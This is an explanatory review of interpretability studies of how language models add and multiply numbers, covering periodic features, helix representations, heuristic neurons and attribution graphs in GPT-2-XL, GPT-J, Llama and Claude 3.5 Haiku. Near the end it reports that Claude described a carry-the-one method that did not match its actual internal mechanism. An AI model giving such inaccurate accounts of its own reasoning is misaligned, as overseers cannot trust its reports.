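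The slow wave doesn't have to be exact. If it peaked at 111 instead of 108, the total would still be highest at 108, because 108 is the closest number to 111 that ends in 8. GPT-2-XL seems to depend on this tolerance. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the wave of period 520, the model's answers were scattered around the correct one, and more than 96% were wrong. When they kept only the wave of period 2, 99.59% of its answers were correctly odd or even.

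### Removing the slow or the fast waves

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model uses these waves by filtering them out. Their filter removes the chosen waves from the logits that a layer's output produces, while changing that output as little as possible. They counted waves with a period of 10.4 or less as high-frequency and the rest as low-frequency, and measured accuracy on the whole test set.

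| Waves removed | From attention and MLP layers | From attention only | From MLP only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency (slow) | 5.9% | 99.1% | 35.9% |
| High-frequency (fast) | 27.1% | 78.4% | 98.1% |

The model's accuracy depends on both slow and fast waves. Removing slow waves from both types of layer lowers it from 99.7% to 5.9%, and removing fast waves lowers it to 27.1%.

After the researchers removed slow waves from the MLP layers, the model's wrong answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still correct. After they removed fast waves from the attention layers, the wrong answers were off by less than 6, so the model still got the approximate size right but not the last digit. The table and the errors both indicate that slow waves supply the size and fast waves supply the last digit, although one sentence in the paper reverses these roles.

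Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly compute its last digit. The evidence for this division is stronger for the slow waves, since removing them from attention lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. For the fast waves, the two types of layer can partly replace each other. Removing the fast waves from attention lowers accuracy by 21 points and removing them from the MLPs lowers it by less than 2, but removing them from both lowers it by 73. The MLPs must therefore carry enough information about the last digit for the model to solve most problems when attention no longer supplies it.

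GPT-2-XL also showed waves of similar periods after fine-tuning on multiplication with products up to 10,000, along with a wave of period about 3.3, but its validation accuracy was only 74.58%. Periodic features are evidently not enough for reliable multiplication, although the comparison with addition is uneven because many products are too large for a single token.

### What pretraining contributes

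The periodic features were present before fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues found the same periods in the model's number embeddings (the vectors it assigns to number tokens before the first layer) and in those of several other pretrained models.

They then trained GPT-2-XL on the addition problems starting from random weights instead of the pretrained ones. This version reached 94.44% accuracy on the test set and showed no sign of Fourier features. All of its answers were within 2 of the correct sum, and many were off by one. Such errors are expected from a model that estimates the size of the sum without working out the last digit separately.

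The contrast was larger in a smaller model, GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters. Trained from scratch, it reached only 53.95% accuracy. It reached 100% when it was given pretrained number embeddings that stayed fixed while the rest of the model trained from random values. The outcome was the same with five random starting points.

Pretrained embeddings clearly help, but the experiment transferred them whole, including features that are not periodic. It therefore does not show which features caused the improvement. A stricter test would remove only the periodic features from the embeddings and train again.

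Some of the same researchers later qualified the link between periodic patterns and useful features. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and also in a plain list of how often each number occurs in the training text. They then tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding, scoring it from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect. The classifier scored 85 with embeddings from a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and GPT-J. With embeddings from an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text, it scored at chance level, even though the LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger.

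For example, suppose the numbers from 0 to 999 lie in order on a line, with a wider gap after every tenth number. The gaps repeat every ten numbers, so Fourier analysis shows a strong wave of period 10. But numbers that end in 8 are spread along the whole line, between numbers with other endings. A classifier that can only divide the line into ten stretches gets at most 10.9% of last digits right, barely more than the 10% expected from guessing.

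This weakens any argument that relies on peaks in embeddings alone. It does not affect the filtering experiments on GPT-2-XL, because they show that accuracy depends on the waves. Pretrained transformers also seem to have the usable kind of feature, since Fu and colleagues could read off remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

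Without pretraining, their models learned different features on sums with single-token operands and answers, depending on the training method and the random starting point, and one of two otherwise identical runs never learned to answer new sums. But models trained from scratch on sums of up to nine digits, which need several tokens, developed clear periodic features. Pretraining on ordinary text is therefore only one source of such features, and how the text produces them is a separate question.

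### Errors in multiples of ten

The wave account predicts that wrong answers will often be off by a multiple of ten. The estimate of size is less exact than the choice of last digit, so it should fail more often, and when only the size is wrong, the last digit remains correct. Suppose the slow wave in the example peaks at 115 instead of 108. The fast waves still favour numbers that end in 8, and the closest of these to 115 is 118, so the answer is off by ten.

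Zhou and colleagues checked this on models they had not fine-tuned. They gave GPT-J and Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, four solved examples and then the test problems. Of the wrong answers, 93% of GPT-J's and 73% of Phi-2's were off by a multiple of ten. With random last digits, the share would be about 10%. Both models also had large waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in their last 15 layers.

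Three models whose internals are not public made similar errors when given no examples. Such errors made up 100% of the mistakes by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 87% of those by Google's PaLM-2. These percentages are weaker evidence, because a very accurate model makes few errors to count and nobody outside the companies can check for the waves.

The error pattern counts against a model that simply places numbers on a line and estimates the answer, since its most common mistakes would be off by one or two. But several other mechanisms would also produce multiples of ten:

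- A model that adds column by column could miss a carry and answer 65 to 27 + 48, where the correct sum is 75. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports carry errors of this kind in much longer sums.
- A model that represents each digit separately could get the tens digit wrong and the others right.
- Even a model that recalls stored sums could do it, if it confused 15 with 25 and retrieved the answer to 25 + 93.

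Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models represent each digit of a number separately. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. The model solved about half of the seven-number problems. Memorization is unlikely to explain these correct answers, because seven two-digit numbers can form about 10<sup>14</sup> problems, far more than any training text could contain.

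Levy and Geva propose that the model represents each decimal digit of a number on its own circle, with the values 0 to 9 arranged around it. They trained probes, simple functions that read a value from the model's internal vectors, on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the remaining 200. Reading the digits one by one recovered the whole number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B, while reading the number from a single large circle worked less than 1% of the time.

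For the last digit, this account is the same as a wave of period 10, but the two accounts differ for the tens digit. On a circle for tens digits, 30 and 39 are at the same point and 40 is one step further on, whereas on a wave of period 100, 39 is much closer to 40 than to 30. To test whether the model uses its digit circles, Levy and Geva moved a number's vector to the opposite side of one circle, which should change that digit by 5. In problems of the form "375 + 0 =", the answer changed exactly as intended in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit. That is far above the 0.1% expected from a random replacement, but low enough to suggest, as Levy and Geva acknowledge, that the model also stores numbers in other ways.

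### The helix in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark also combine circles, but add a straight line for size. They studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, without fine-tuning any of them. They model the vector for a number $a$ at a given layer as

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^T$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

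$B(a)$ lists nine quantities: the number itself and its two coordinates on each of four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$, which Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to the model's vectors, converts these quantities into the 4,096 values that GPT-J uses at each token position. With only one circle, the numbers would lie on an ordinary helix, like the thread of a screw. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix.

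They chose periods of 2, 5 and 10 because these stood out in GPT-J's vectors after the first layer, and 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten. The period of 2 was visible when they analysed the numbers from 0 to 359 but disappeared when they added one more number. They kept it because later experiments showed that the model uses it.

Representing numbers only as positions on a straight line would make addition unreliable. In GPT-J, a line can fit the main part of the number vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.997, where 1 is perfect. But when Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers by adding their positions on this line, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself gets more than 80% right. A small position error on the line can turn 41 into 42, whereas the two numbers are on opposite sides of a circle with period 2.

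### Adding with the Clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark took the name "Clock" from earlier research on small networks. The procedure uses one dial for each circle of the helix, not only the dial with a hundred positions. To add 23 and 18, each dial turns by the first number and then by the second:

| Period of dial | Position of 23 | Position of 18 | Position of the sum | Answers that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
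| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Numbers ending in 1 or 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 1 | Numbers ending in 1 |
| 100 | 23 | 18 | 41 | 41 and 141 |

The linear part of the helix can distinguish 41 from 141. The period-10 component wraps around past zero and the period-100 component represents the tens, without a carry passing between them.

GPT-J represents numbers as helices and processes them along the route outlined earlier. Much of the helical structure forms in the first layer, since a helix matches the vectors far better after that layer than before it. Attention heads copy the operand helices to the last token, MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits. A few attention heads also assist the MLPs.

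Twenty of GPT-J's 448 attention heads account for 83.9% of the effect of all heads, and 11 of its 28 MLPs account for 95% of the effect of all MLPs. Of the 20 heads, 11 mainly carry the operands, five mainly write the answer to the logits, and four do some of both.

The MLPs' inputs and outputs support dividing them into two groups. The outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 increasingly resemble the helix for the sum, and later layers use them as input. From layer 19, the outputs resemble that helix less and affect the logits more directly. The inputs to individual neurons also change, depending mainly on the two operands before layer 19 and mainly on the sum from then on.

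How the MLPs perform the rotation is unknown. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that they use an identity from trigonometry, which for a dial of period $T$ is

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T} = \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\cos\frac{2\pi b}{T} - \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\sin\frac{2\pi b}{T}$$

They could not isolate this calculation in the model. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence for the operand helices and the sum helix than for the step between them. Nikankin and colleagues interpret the neurons in that step as separate rules rather than one algorithm.

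### Patching the helix into the model

A curve can fit a model's vectors even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the real vector for one number with the vector that the helix fit gives for another. For example, they might run GPT-J on 40 + 18, replace the vector for 40 with the fitted vector for 23, and measure how much the logit of 41 (23 + 18) rises. The score is this change in logit, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts.

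They compared the helix with four alternatives. The full layer is the model's own vector for 23 and shows how much a patch can achieve. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the nine directions in which the vectors vary most. The circles are the helix without its linear part. The polynomial uses nine powers of $a$, with no periodic terms. The table gives each method's highest score at any layer.

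| Task | Full layer | Helix | Circles | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

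For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the effect of the full vector. PCA with the same number of dimensions achieves 73%, even though its dimensions capture as much variation as possible. The polynomial achieves 37%, so the periodic terms matter. In a separate test, removing the helix from the vectors reduces performance about as much as removing the whole vector. The helix is therefore necessary and nearly sufficient to represent an operand in addition.

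The helix does worse than PCA on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. In multiplication it achieves only 66% of the full effect, barely more than the polynomial. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that number vectors contain further structure used in these tasks. This could help explain why GPT-J is much less accurate at multiplying than at adding the same operands. However, they tested multiplication only by 1.5, not products of two varying numbers.

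### The same features in Llama

The helix for the sum has a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama also uses other methods, perhaps because its MLPs are designed differently. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama3.1-8B in more detail and found that periodic features are central to its addition too. They identified 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total there, that form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

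Setting the output of these 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Most of the additional errors in that case came from sums of two large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues think they may have missed some neurons with long periods.

Two of the neurons have a period of 2. Removing only those two shifted probability from the correct answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. This agrees with the role Zhou and colleagues attributed to fast waves in GPT-2-XL.

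Llama also uses these neurons for calendar questions. To find the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the internal state from such a question into an ordinary addition problem, the model often output 14. They could also change the answers to calendar questions by changing the periodic features, but they had to strengthen them tenfold, which suggests that later layers also use other information.

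### Numbers above 99 and numbers left out of the fit

The helix covers the numbers from 0 to 99, which are all common in text. Kantamneni and Tegmark also examined GPT-J's vectors for numbers up to 360 and found a sharp break at 100 along the direction in which they vary most. They take this as a sign that the model represents three-digit numbers in a different space. Zhou and colleagues found periodic logits in GPT-J on sums of numbers up to 260, so the periodicity continues beyond 99. But a helix fitted to two-digit numbers may give the wrong vector for 150, even though 150 is a single token that the model has seen often.

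From 0 to 99, the helix also works for numbers that the researchers did not use to fit it. In one test, they fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched in the predicted vectors for the other 20%, and it still did better than PCA. In another, they fitted a helix with a single circle of period 100 to all numbers except those ending in 3, then projected the vectors of 3, 13, 23 and so on into the same space. Each landed roughly where it should; 93, for instance, fell between 89 and 95. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the resulting helix had no effect on the model's answers, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit an arbitrary arrangement.

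These numbers were not used to fit the curve, but all of them appeared many times in GPT-J's pretraining data. The tests show that the model arranges numbers from its training data in a regular pattern, but not where it would place a number absent from that data.

### Why GPT-J is often off by ten

More than half of GPT-J's wrong answers to sums of numbers below 100 were numbers. Of these numeric answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. The total, 73.6%, is lower than the 93% that Zhou and colleagues report, but it counts only errors of exactly 10, and the range of numbers and the prompt also differed.

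Kantamneni and Tegmark considered two explanations for answers that are off by 10. The model might fail to carry when it builds the helix for the sum, or it might build the helix correctly and misread it. If missed carries were responsible, answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the units digits add up to ten or more, as in 27 + 48. The researchers found no significant difference in a statistical test and rejected this explanation. Missed carries also could not explain answers that are 10 too high, which would require an extra carry.

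They therefore favour the explanation that the errors arise when the model reads the helix. The most common period in GPT-J's final logits is 10, so when the correct answer is 41, the logits of 31 and 51 are also high. Logits also tend to fall as numbers get larger, so 31 tends to have a higher logit than 51. This would explain why answers are more often too low than too high, and why the model makes more mistakes on large operands. The evidence for this explanation comes from inspecting the logits. A more direct test would be to remove the downward slope and check whether the errors disappear.

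The calendar questions are a clearer case of a correct sum followed by a wrong answer. When Llama gave the wrong month, Feucht and colleagues copied its internal state into an addition problem, and in 63% of these trials the model printed the correct sum. In those trials, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month. Ordinary addition does not need that conversion, so this result does not confirm the explanation for GPT-J.

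Other research suggests that some errors begin earlier, in how models represent the operands. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues built a probe that assumes number embeddings follow a wave-like pattern. It recovered the values of numbers almost perfectly in a range of open models. How precisely a model's embeddings followed the pattern explained a large part of its errors in elementary arithmetic, and adjusting the embeddings to fit it better reduced those errors. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) applied similar probes to the internal vectors of Llama 3.2 3B during a calculation. The probes recovered the correct result much more reliably when the model went on to answer correctly, so in many failures the result may already have been wrong or unclear before the model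 answered.

Imprecise operands should cause mistakes whatever the answer is. If the model instead misreads the result, mistakes should depend on the answer, so 23 + 18 and 20 + 21, which both equal 41, should be about equally difficult. Sorting GPT-J's errors by operand and by answer would help separate these two sources of error.

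## Neurons that each follow a simple rule

The Clock account does not explain how GPT-J's MLPs turn two operands into a sum. Nikankin and colleagues examined this step neuron by neuron in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", combining many partial rules rather than following a single algorithm. In their account, a neuron carries out each rule by slightly raising the logits of the answers that fit it. Their experiments explain correct answers well but do little to predict which problems a model will get wrong.

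### From the whole model to 200 neurons per layer

To find the circuit in Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues patched each attention head and each MLP in turn, on 100 problems per operation. The circuit they settled on contains all the MLPs but few attention heads: six each for addition, subtraction and division, and 20 for multiplication. They then took another 100 problems per operation and replaced the output of every component outside the circuit with its average. The score on this test is the circuit's faithfulness:

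$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}$$

$NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. $M$ is the full model, $c$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. The full model answers all the test problems correctly, so $NL(M)$ is 1. If $NL$ were 0.5 with everything ablated and 0.98 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness would be 0.48 / 0.5 = 0.96. The average for Llama3-8B is also 0.96, with scores ranging from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction.

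A faithfulness of 0.96 doesn't mean the circuit gets 96% of problems right. In the invented example, another token has a slightly higher logit than the correct answer, so the model would print the wrong number.

When the researchers patched the MLP neurons one at a time, only a few in each layer had much effect. The circuit remained highly faithful with just 200 neurons, about 1.5% of the total, in each middle and late layer, or 3,200 neurons per operation over 16 layers. The four operations use partly different neurons. On average, two operations share 54% of all the neurons that either one uses.

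### Five types of rule

Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each of these neurons fires for every pair of operands from 0 to 300. Many of the plots show recognisable patterns, which the researchers sorted into five types. The examples are from Llama3-8B, except the last, which only illustrates the definition.

| Type | When the neuron fires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 |
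| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Subtractions with a result divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Additions with a 6 in the tens place of the result |
| Equal operands | Both operands are the same | Subtractions such as 68 − 68, for which the neuron promotes 0 |
| Multiple results | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | Divisions that give 4, 5 or 7 |

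Some neurons promote answers directly. One neuron in layer 31 fires for sums in the 250s, and the ten number tokens it promotes most are 250 to 259. Other neurons respond to a single operand and seem to prepare information for later layers. A neuron in layer 16 fires when the first operand is below about 50, but the tokens it promotes most, such as 922 and 169, have no obvious connection with the answer.

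An automatic procedure matched neurons to rules. If $k$ problems satisfy a rule, such as "the result ends in 8", the procedure selects the $k$ problems on which a neuron is most active and checks how many of them satisfy the rule. For neurons that promote answers directly, it also considers how much the neuron raises the correct answer's logit. A neuron matches a rule if at least 60% of the $k$ problems selected satisfy it. A neuron can match several rules, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one.

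How impressive this is depends on the rule. The rule "the first operand is even" covers half of all problems, so a neuron that fired at random would score about 50%. But only about one problem in a hundred has a result ending in 58, so a score of 60% on that rule is very unlikely to be chance. The researchers also drew up the list of types after looking at the neurons. They acknowledge that people tend to find patterns that make sense to them, and that the model may divide up the work differently.

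### How small pushes add up to 158

The table shows how four rules could together identify 158 as the answer to the running example, 226 − 68, without any single neuron having to do so. Nikankin and colleagues found rules of these types, but the sizes of the pushes are invented.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | 5 in the tens place | Even | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **158** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | **6** |
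| 168 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 258 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 148 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Every rule also promotes many wrong answers, but no wrong answer satisfies all four. The rules are partly redundant, so 158 still leads 5 to 4 without the rule for even numbers. Without the rule for the tens digit, 158 and 168 tie at 5, and a small contribution from elsewhere would decide between them.

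### What breaks when the rules are removed

If this account is right, removing the neurons for one rule should mostly reduce accuracy on problems that rule applies to. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by setting all the neurons for a rule to zero. For each rule, they used 100 problems that fit it and 100 that did not, all of which Llama3-8B normally solves. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the problems that fit the rule, and by less on the others.

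Most answers are still correct after the drop of 29 points, and the researchers give two reasons. Some neurons fire on only part of the problems their rule covers, so removing them doesn't affect the rest. The model also uses several rules for each problem, and the remaining ones are often enough, as in the table when the rule for even numbers is missing.

They therefore ran a second test, in which they removed neurons for several rules at once. For each problem, they identified the rules that apply to its operands and correct answer, and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply. This is the strongest evidence for the account, because the researchers could tell from the numbers in a problem which neurons it would depend on. The effect also appeared in the other three models,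 but was weaker in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B than in Llama3-70B.

Both tests show that the neurons matter for the problems their labels describe, but not that the neurons work separately. Disabling parts of a single coordinated procedure would also do the most damage on the problems where those parts are most active.

### The same rules through training

A model might first learn another method and later replace it with rules. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from every 10,000 training steps, starting at step 23,000, when the model first did reasonably well at arithmetic, and ending at step 143,000, the end of training.

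The final rule neurons appeared gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, the researchers measured the circuit's faithfulness with all the neurons that followed a rule at that point, then with only those that kept their rule until the end of training. The neurons that kept their rule accounted for 79% of the rule neurons' contribution on average, and the rest came from rules that later dropped out. Ablating the 25 best-matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so there is no sign of an earlier method that worked without the rules.

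The researchers suggest that models may learn simple strategies early and then keep reinforcing them, and that better arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture. They do not distinguish between common and rare numbers, so it is unclear whether rules form first for frequent operands. If so, this could explain why the gap between frequent and rare numbers widens as the larger Pythia models train.

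### Why the rules don't predict a single failure

Llama3-8B answers 97% of the additions correctly, 96% of the subtractions, 92% of the divisions and 84% of the multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues considered two ways a bag of rules could produce the remaining errors. A problem might have too few matching neurons, or it might have enough, but they might fire too weakly or do too little to promote the correct answer. They compared 50 problems that the model solved with 50 that it got wrong.

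The first explanation failed because the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, not fewer. Listing the rules that apply to a problem therefore doesn't show whether the model is likely to fail on it.

The second explanation had slightly more support. For each problem, the researchers added up how much the rule neurons raised the logit of the correct answer. The total was slightly higher for problems the model solved. They concluded that the model errs mainly because these neurons promote the correct answer too weakly.

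A slight difference between the averages of two groups of 50 is weak evidence for that conclusion and would help little in predicting a single error. The two groups may also contain different mixes of operations. Llama3-8B fails on 8% of divisions but only 3% of additions, so a random sample of failures probably contains more divisions than a random sample of successes, and division has a type of rule that addition lacks.

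The measurement also leaves out competing answers, although the model's choice depends on an answer's lead over its nearest rival. In the table above, 158 could keep its total of 6 and still lose if the rules gave 168 a total of 7. Measuring this lead would better separate correct from incorrect answers. But if the measurement included every component, it would reproduce the model's output, so it would be no more useful for forecasting than running the model and checking the answer.

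To predict errors on new numbers, one would need to know beforehand why a neuron fires weakly on some problems that fit its rule. Nikankin and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to most even first operands but not to 226. They don't explain this exception. It may be related to how often 226 appears in the training text, but they did not test this.

The researchers also chose the neurons using only problems the model answered correctly. This excludes few problems for Llama3-8B, but GPT-J solved only 23% of the additions and 9% of the subtractions with the researchers' prompts, so its circuits for these operations come from a small minority of problems. This selection could easily miss a neuron that promotes wrong answers on the problems GPT-J failed but has little effect on those it solved.

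Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, studied failures more directly by giving three Llama-3 models (about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) the same calculations written as bare sums, word problems and Python code. The most important neurons were largely the same in all three formats. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined when they included less important ones.

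Naganna and colleagues then looked for calculations that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the failures. They conclude that the model uses the same neurons in both formats, and that it fails when these neurons are active in the wrong way.

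This result strengthens the case that these neurons determine the answer, but it doesn't explain why they were wrongly active to begin with. The copied activity comes from a run in which the model was already arriving at the correct answer, so it carries much of that answer with it. The method also requires a format in which the model succeeds, and there may be no such format for a number the model has never seen.

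### Two paths for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic researchers found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and works through the problem 36 + 59. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the same features in other kinds of text.

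Single neurons in a large model often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the model's MLPs with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, only a few hundred of which are active at each token. For a given prompt, they traced which active features raised or lowered which others, and drew the result as a diagram called an attribution graph. Because the substitute is imperfect, they checked the main connections by suppressing groups of features in Claude itself.

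In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. Its features for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. Another path computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which the model prints.

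The graph contains no separate step that carries the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15 to the tens column. A sufficiently accurate estimate of the sum makes that step unnecessary. If the estimate were 89 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be off by ten. A misplaced slow wave would cause the same kind of error in GPT-2-XL.

The feature for the digit pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such an intermediate step. Each feature adds up its inputs and fires if the total is above a threshold. If one part of the total depends on the first operand and another part on the second, the total has the form $f(x,y) = g(x) + h(y)$, and therefore

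$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

Suppose a feature fires when $f$ is above zero, and it should fire whenever the sum is 5. Then $f(1,4)$ and $f(2,3)$ are both positive. Together they equal $f(1,3) + f(2,4)$, so at least one of those terms must also be positive, and the feature wrongly fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature therefore can't detect a sum in one step from separate information about the two operands. It can detect particular combinations, such as a 6 with a 9, and later features can group the combinations that give the same sum.

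The interventions mostly confirmed that the paths are separate. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, the last-digit path stopped working, but the estimate near 92 stayed largely intact. Claude then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the original tens digit. In the reverse test, they suppressed the final 9 of 59. The same pattern would have given 92, but Claude answered 91. Suppressing the digit-pair feature spread Claude's answers over a range of about five numbers.

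The digit-pair feature is also active in text that contains no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The same feature helped the model predict times in a table of astronomical measurements and costs in a spreadsheet.

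Frequency studies could miss examples like these. A count of how often 36 and 59 occur near each other would miss the citation, because 1959 isn't in the text. If models learn digit pairs from such material, they get far more practice at adding than a search for sums would suggest. There are only 100 ordered pairs of last digits, and all of them must be common. If this account is right, a rare operand should cause errors mainly because the model estimates size poorly or hasn't learned which digit the number ends in.

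When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation did not match the mechanism in the graph, so a model's description of its own arithmetic is not a reliable way to predict where it will fail.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they publish are successes. Ameisen and colleagues traced the connections between features across all sums of two numbers below 100, but neither paper analyses the sums that Claude gets wrong.

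### Many rules, or one procedure seen neuron by neuron?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into work that finds an algorithm, such as the Clock, and work that finds heuristics, such as the bag of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as one part of a more complex mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark regard the neurons as parts of the Clock.

The best evidence for the Clock at this level comes from the inputs to GPT-J's neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark selected the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total, which are enough for GPT-J to solve 80% of the test problems with all the others ablated. They described the input to each neuron with one formula:

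$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t \in \{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \left[ c_t\, t + \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} c_{Tt} \cos\frac{2\pi (t - d_{Tt})}{T} \right]$$

The formula combines a straight line and four waves for each operand and for the sum. It has only 27 adjustable values per neuron, although a neuron can respond differently to each of the 10,000 problems. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the neurons' real inputs with the formula's values, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance. The formula fitted the more important neurons better. The neurons also share the same four periods, which would not be expected if they followed unrelated rules.

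The best evidence that neurons follow separate rules is the variety of those rules. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons for equal operands and for remainders after division by 8, and the formula has no term for either. In Claude, Ameisen and colleagues found important features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which waves do not describe well. The rules also cover all four operations, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark propose the Clock only for addition, and their helix explains much less of how GPT-J multiplies.

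For many neurons, though, the two descriptions are hard to tell apart. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave of period 10 that peaks at sums ending in 8, and the neuron fires when the wave is above 0.9. One step from the peak, the wave falls to 0.81, so the neuron fires only for sums ending in 8. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a digit pattern. A neuron with a wave of period 100 that peaks at 41, and a threshold of 0.5, fires for sums from 25 to 57, so on sums below 100 it looks like a range rule.

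Larger sums could distinguish the two descriptions in this last case, because a repeating wave would make the neuron fire again from 125 to 157. Feucht and colleagues saw similar repetition in Llama3.1-8B. When they copied the internal state for 14 into an addition problem, the probability of 114 rose along with that of 14. A rule for numbers near 14 wouldn't explain this, but a rule for numbers ending in 14 would, so the result doesn't show which description is correct.

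A better test is whether the neurons are organised. A single procedure needs neurons that together cover every position on each dial, whereas independent rules could overlap or leave gaps. In Llama3.1-8B, each of the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in layer 18 writes its output to the circle with the same period as its activity. One would expect this of a procedure with one dial per period.

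They also found where the model combines the operands into a sum. In calendar problems, swapping an operand between two prompts just before the layer 18 MLP changed the answer as intended more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the month fell by about 80 percentage points, but they could swap the result instead. Addition showed the same pattern. Most of the combining therefore seems to happen in one layer, which is hard to reconcile with an unordered collection of rules spread over 16 layers. But the researchers had to strengthen the periodic features tenfold to steer the model's answers, so these features may not be the whole mechanism.

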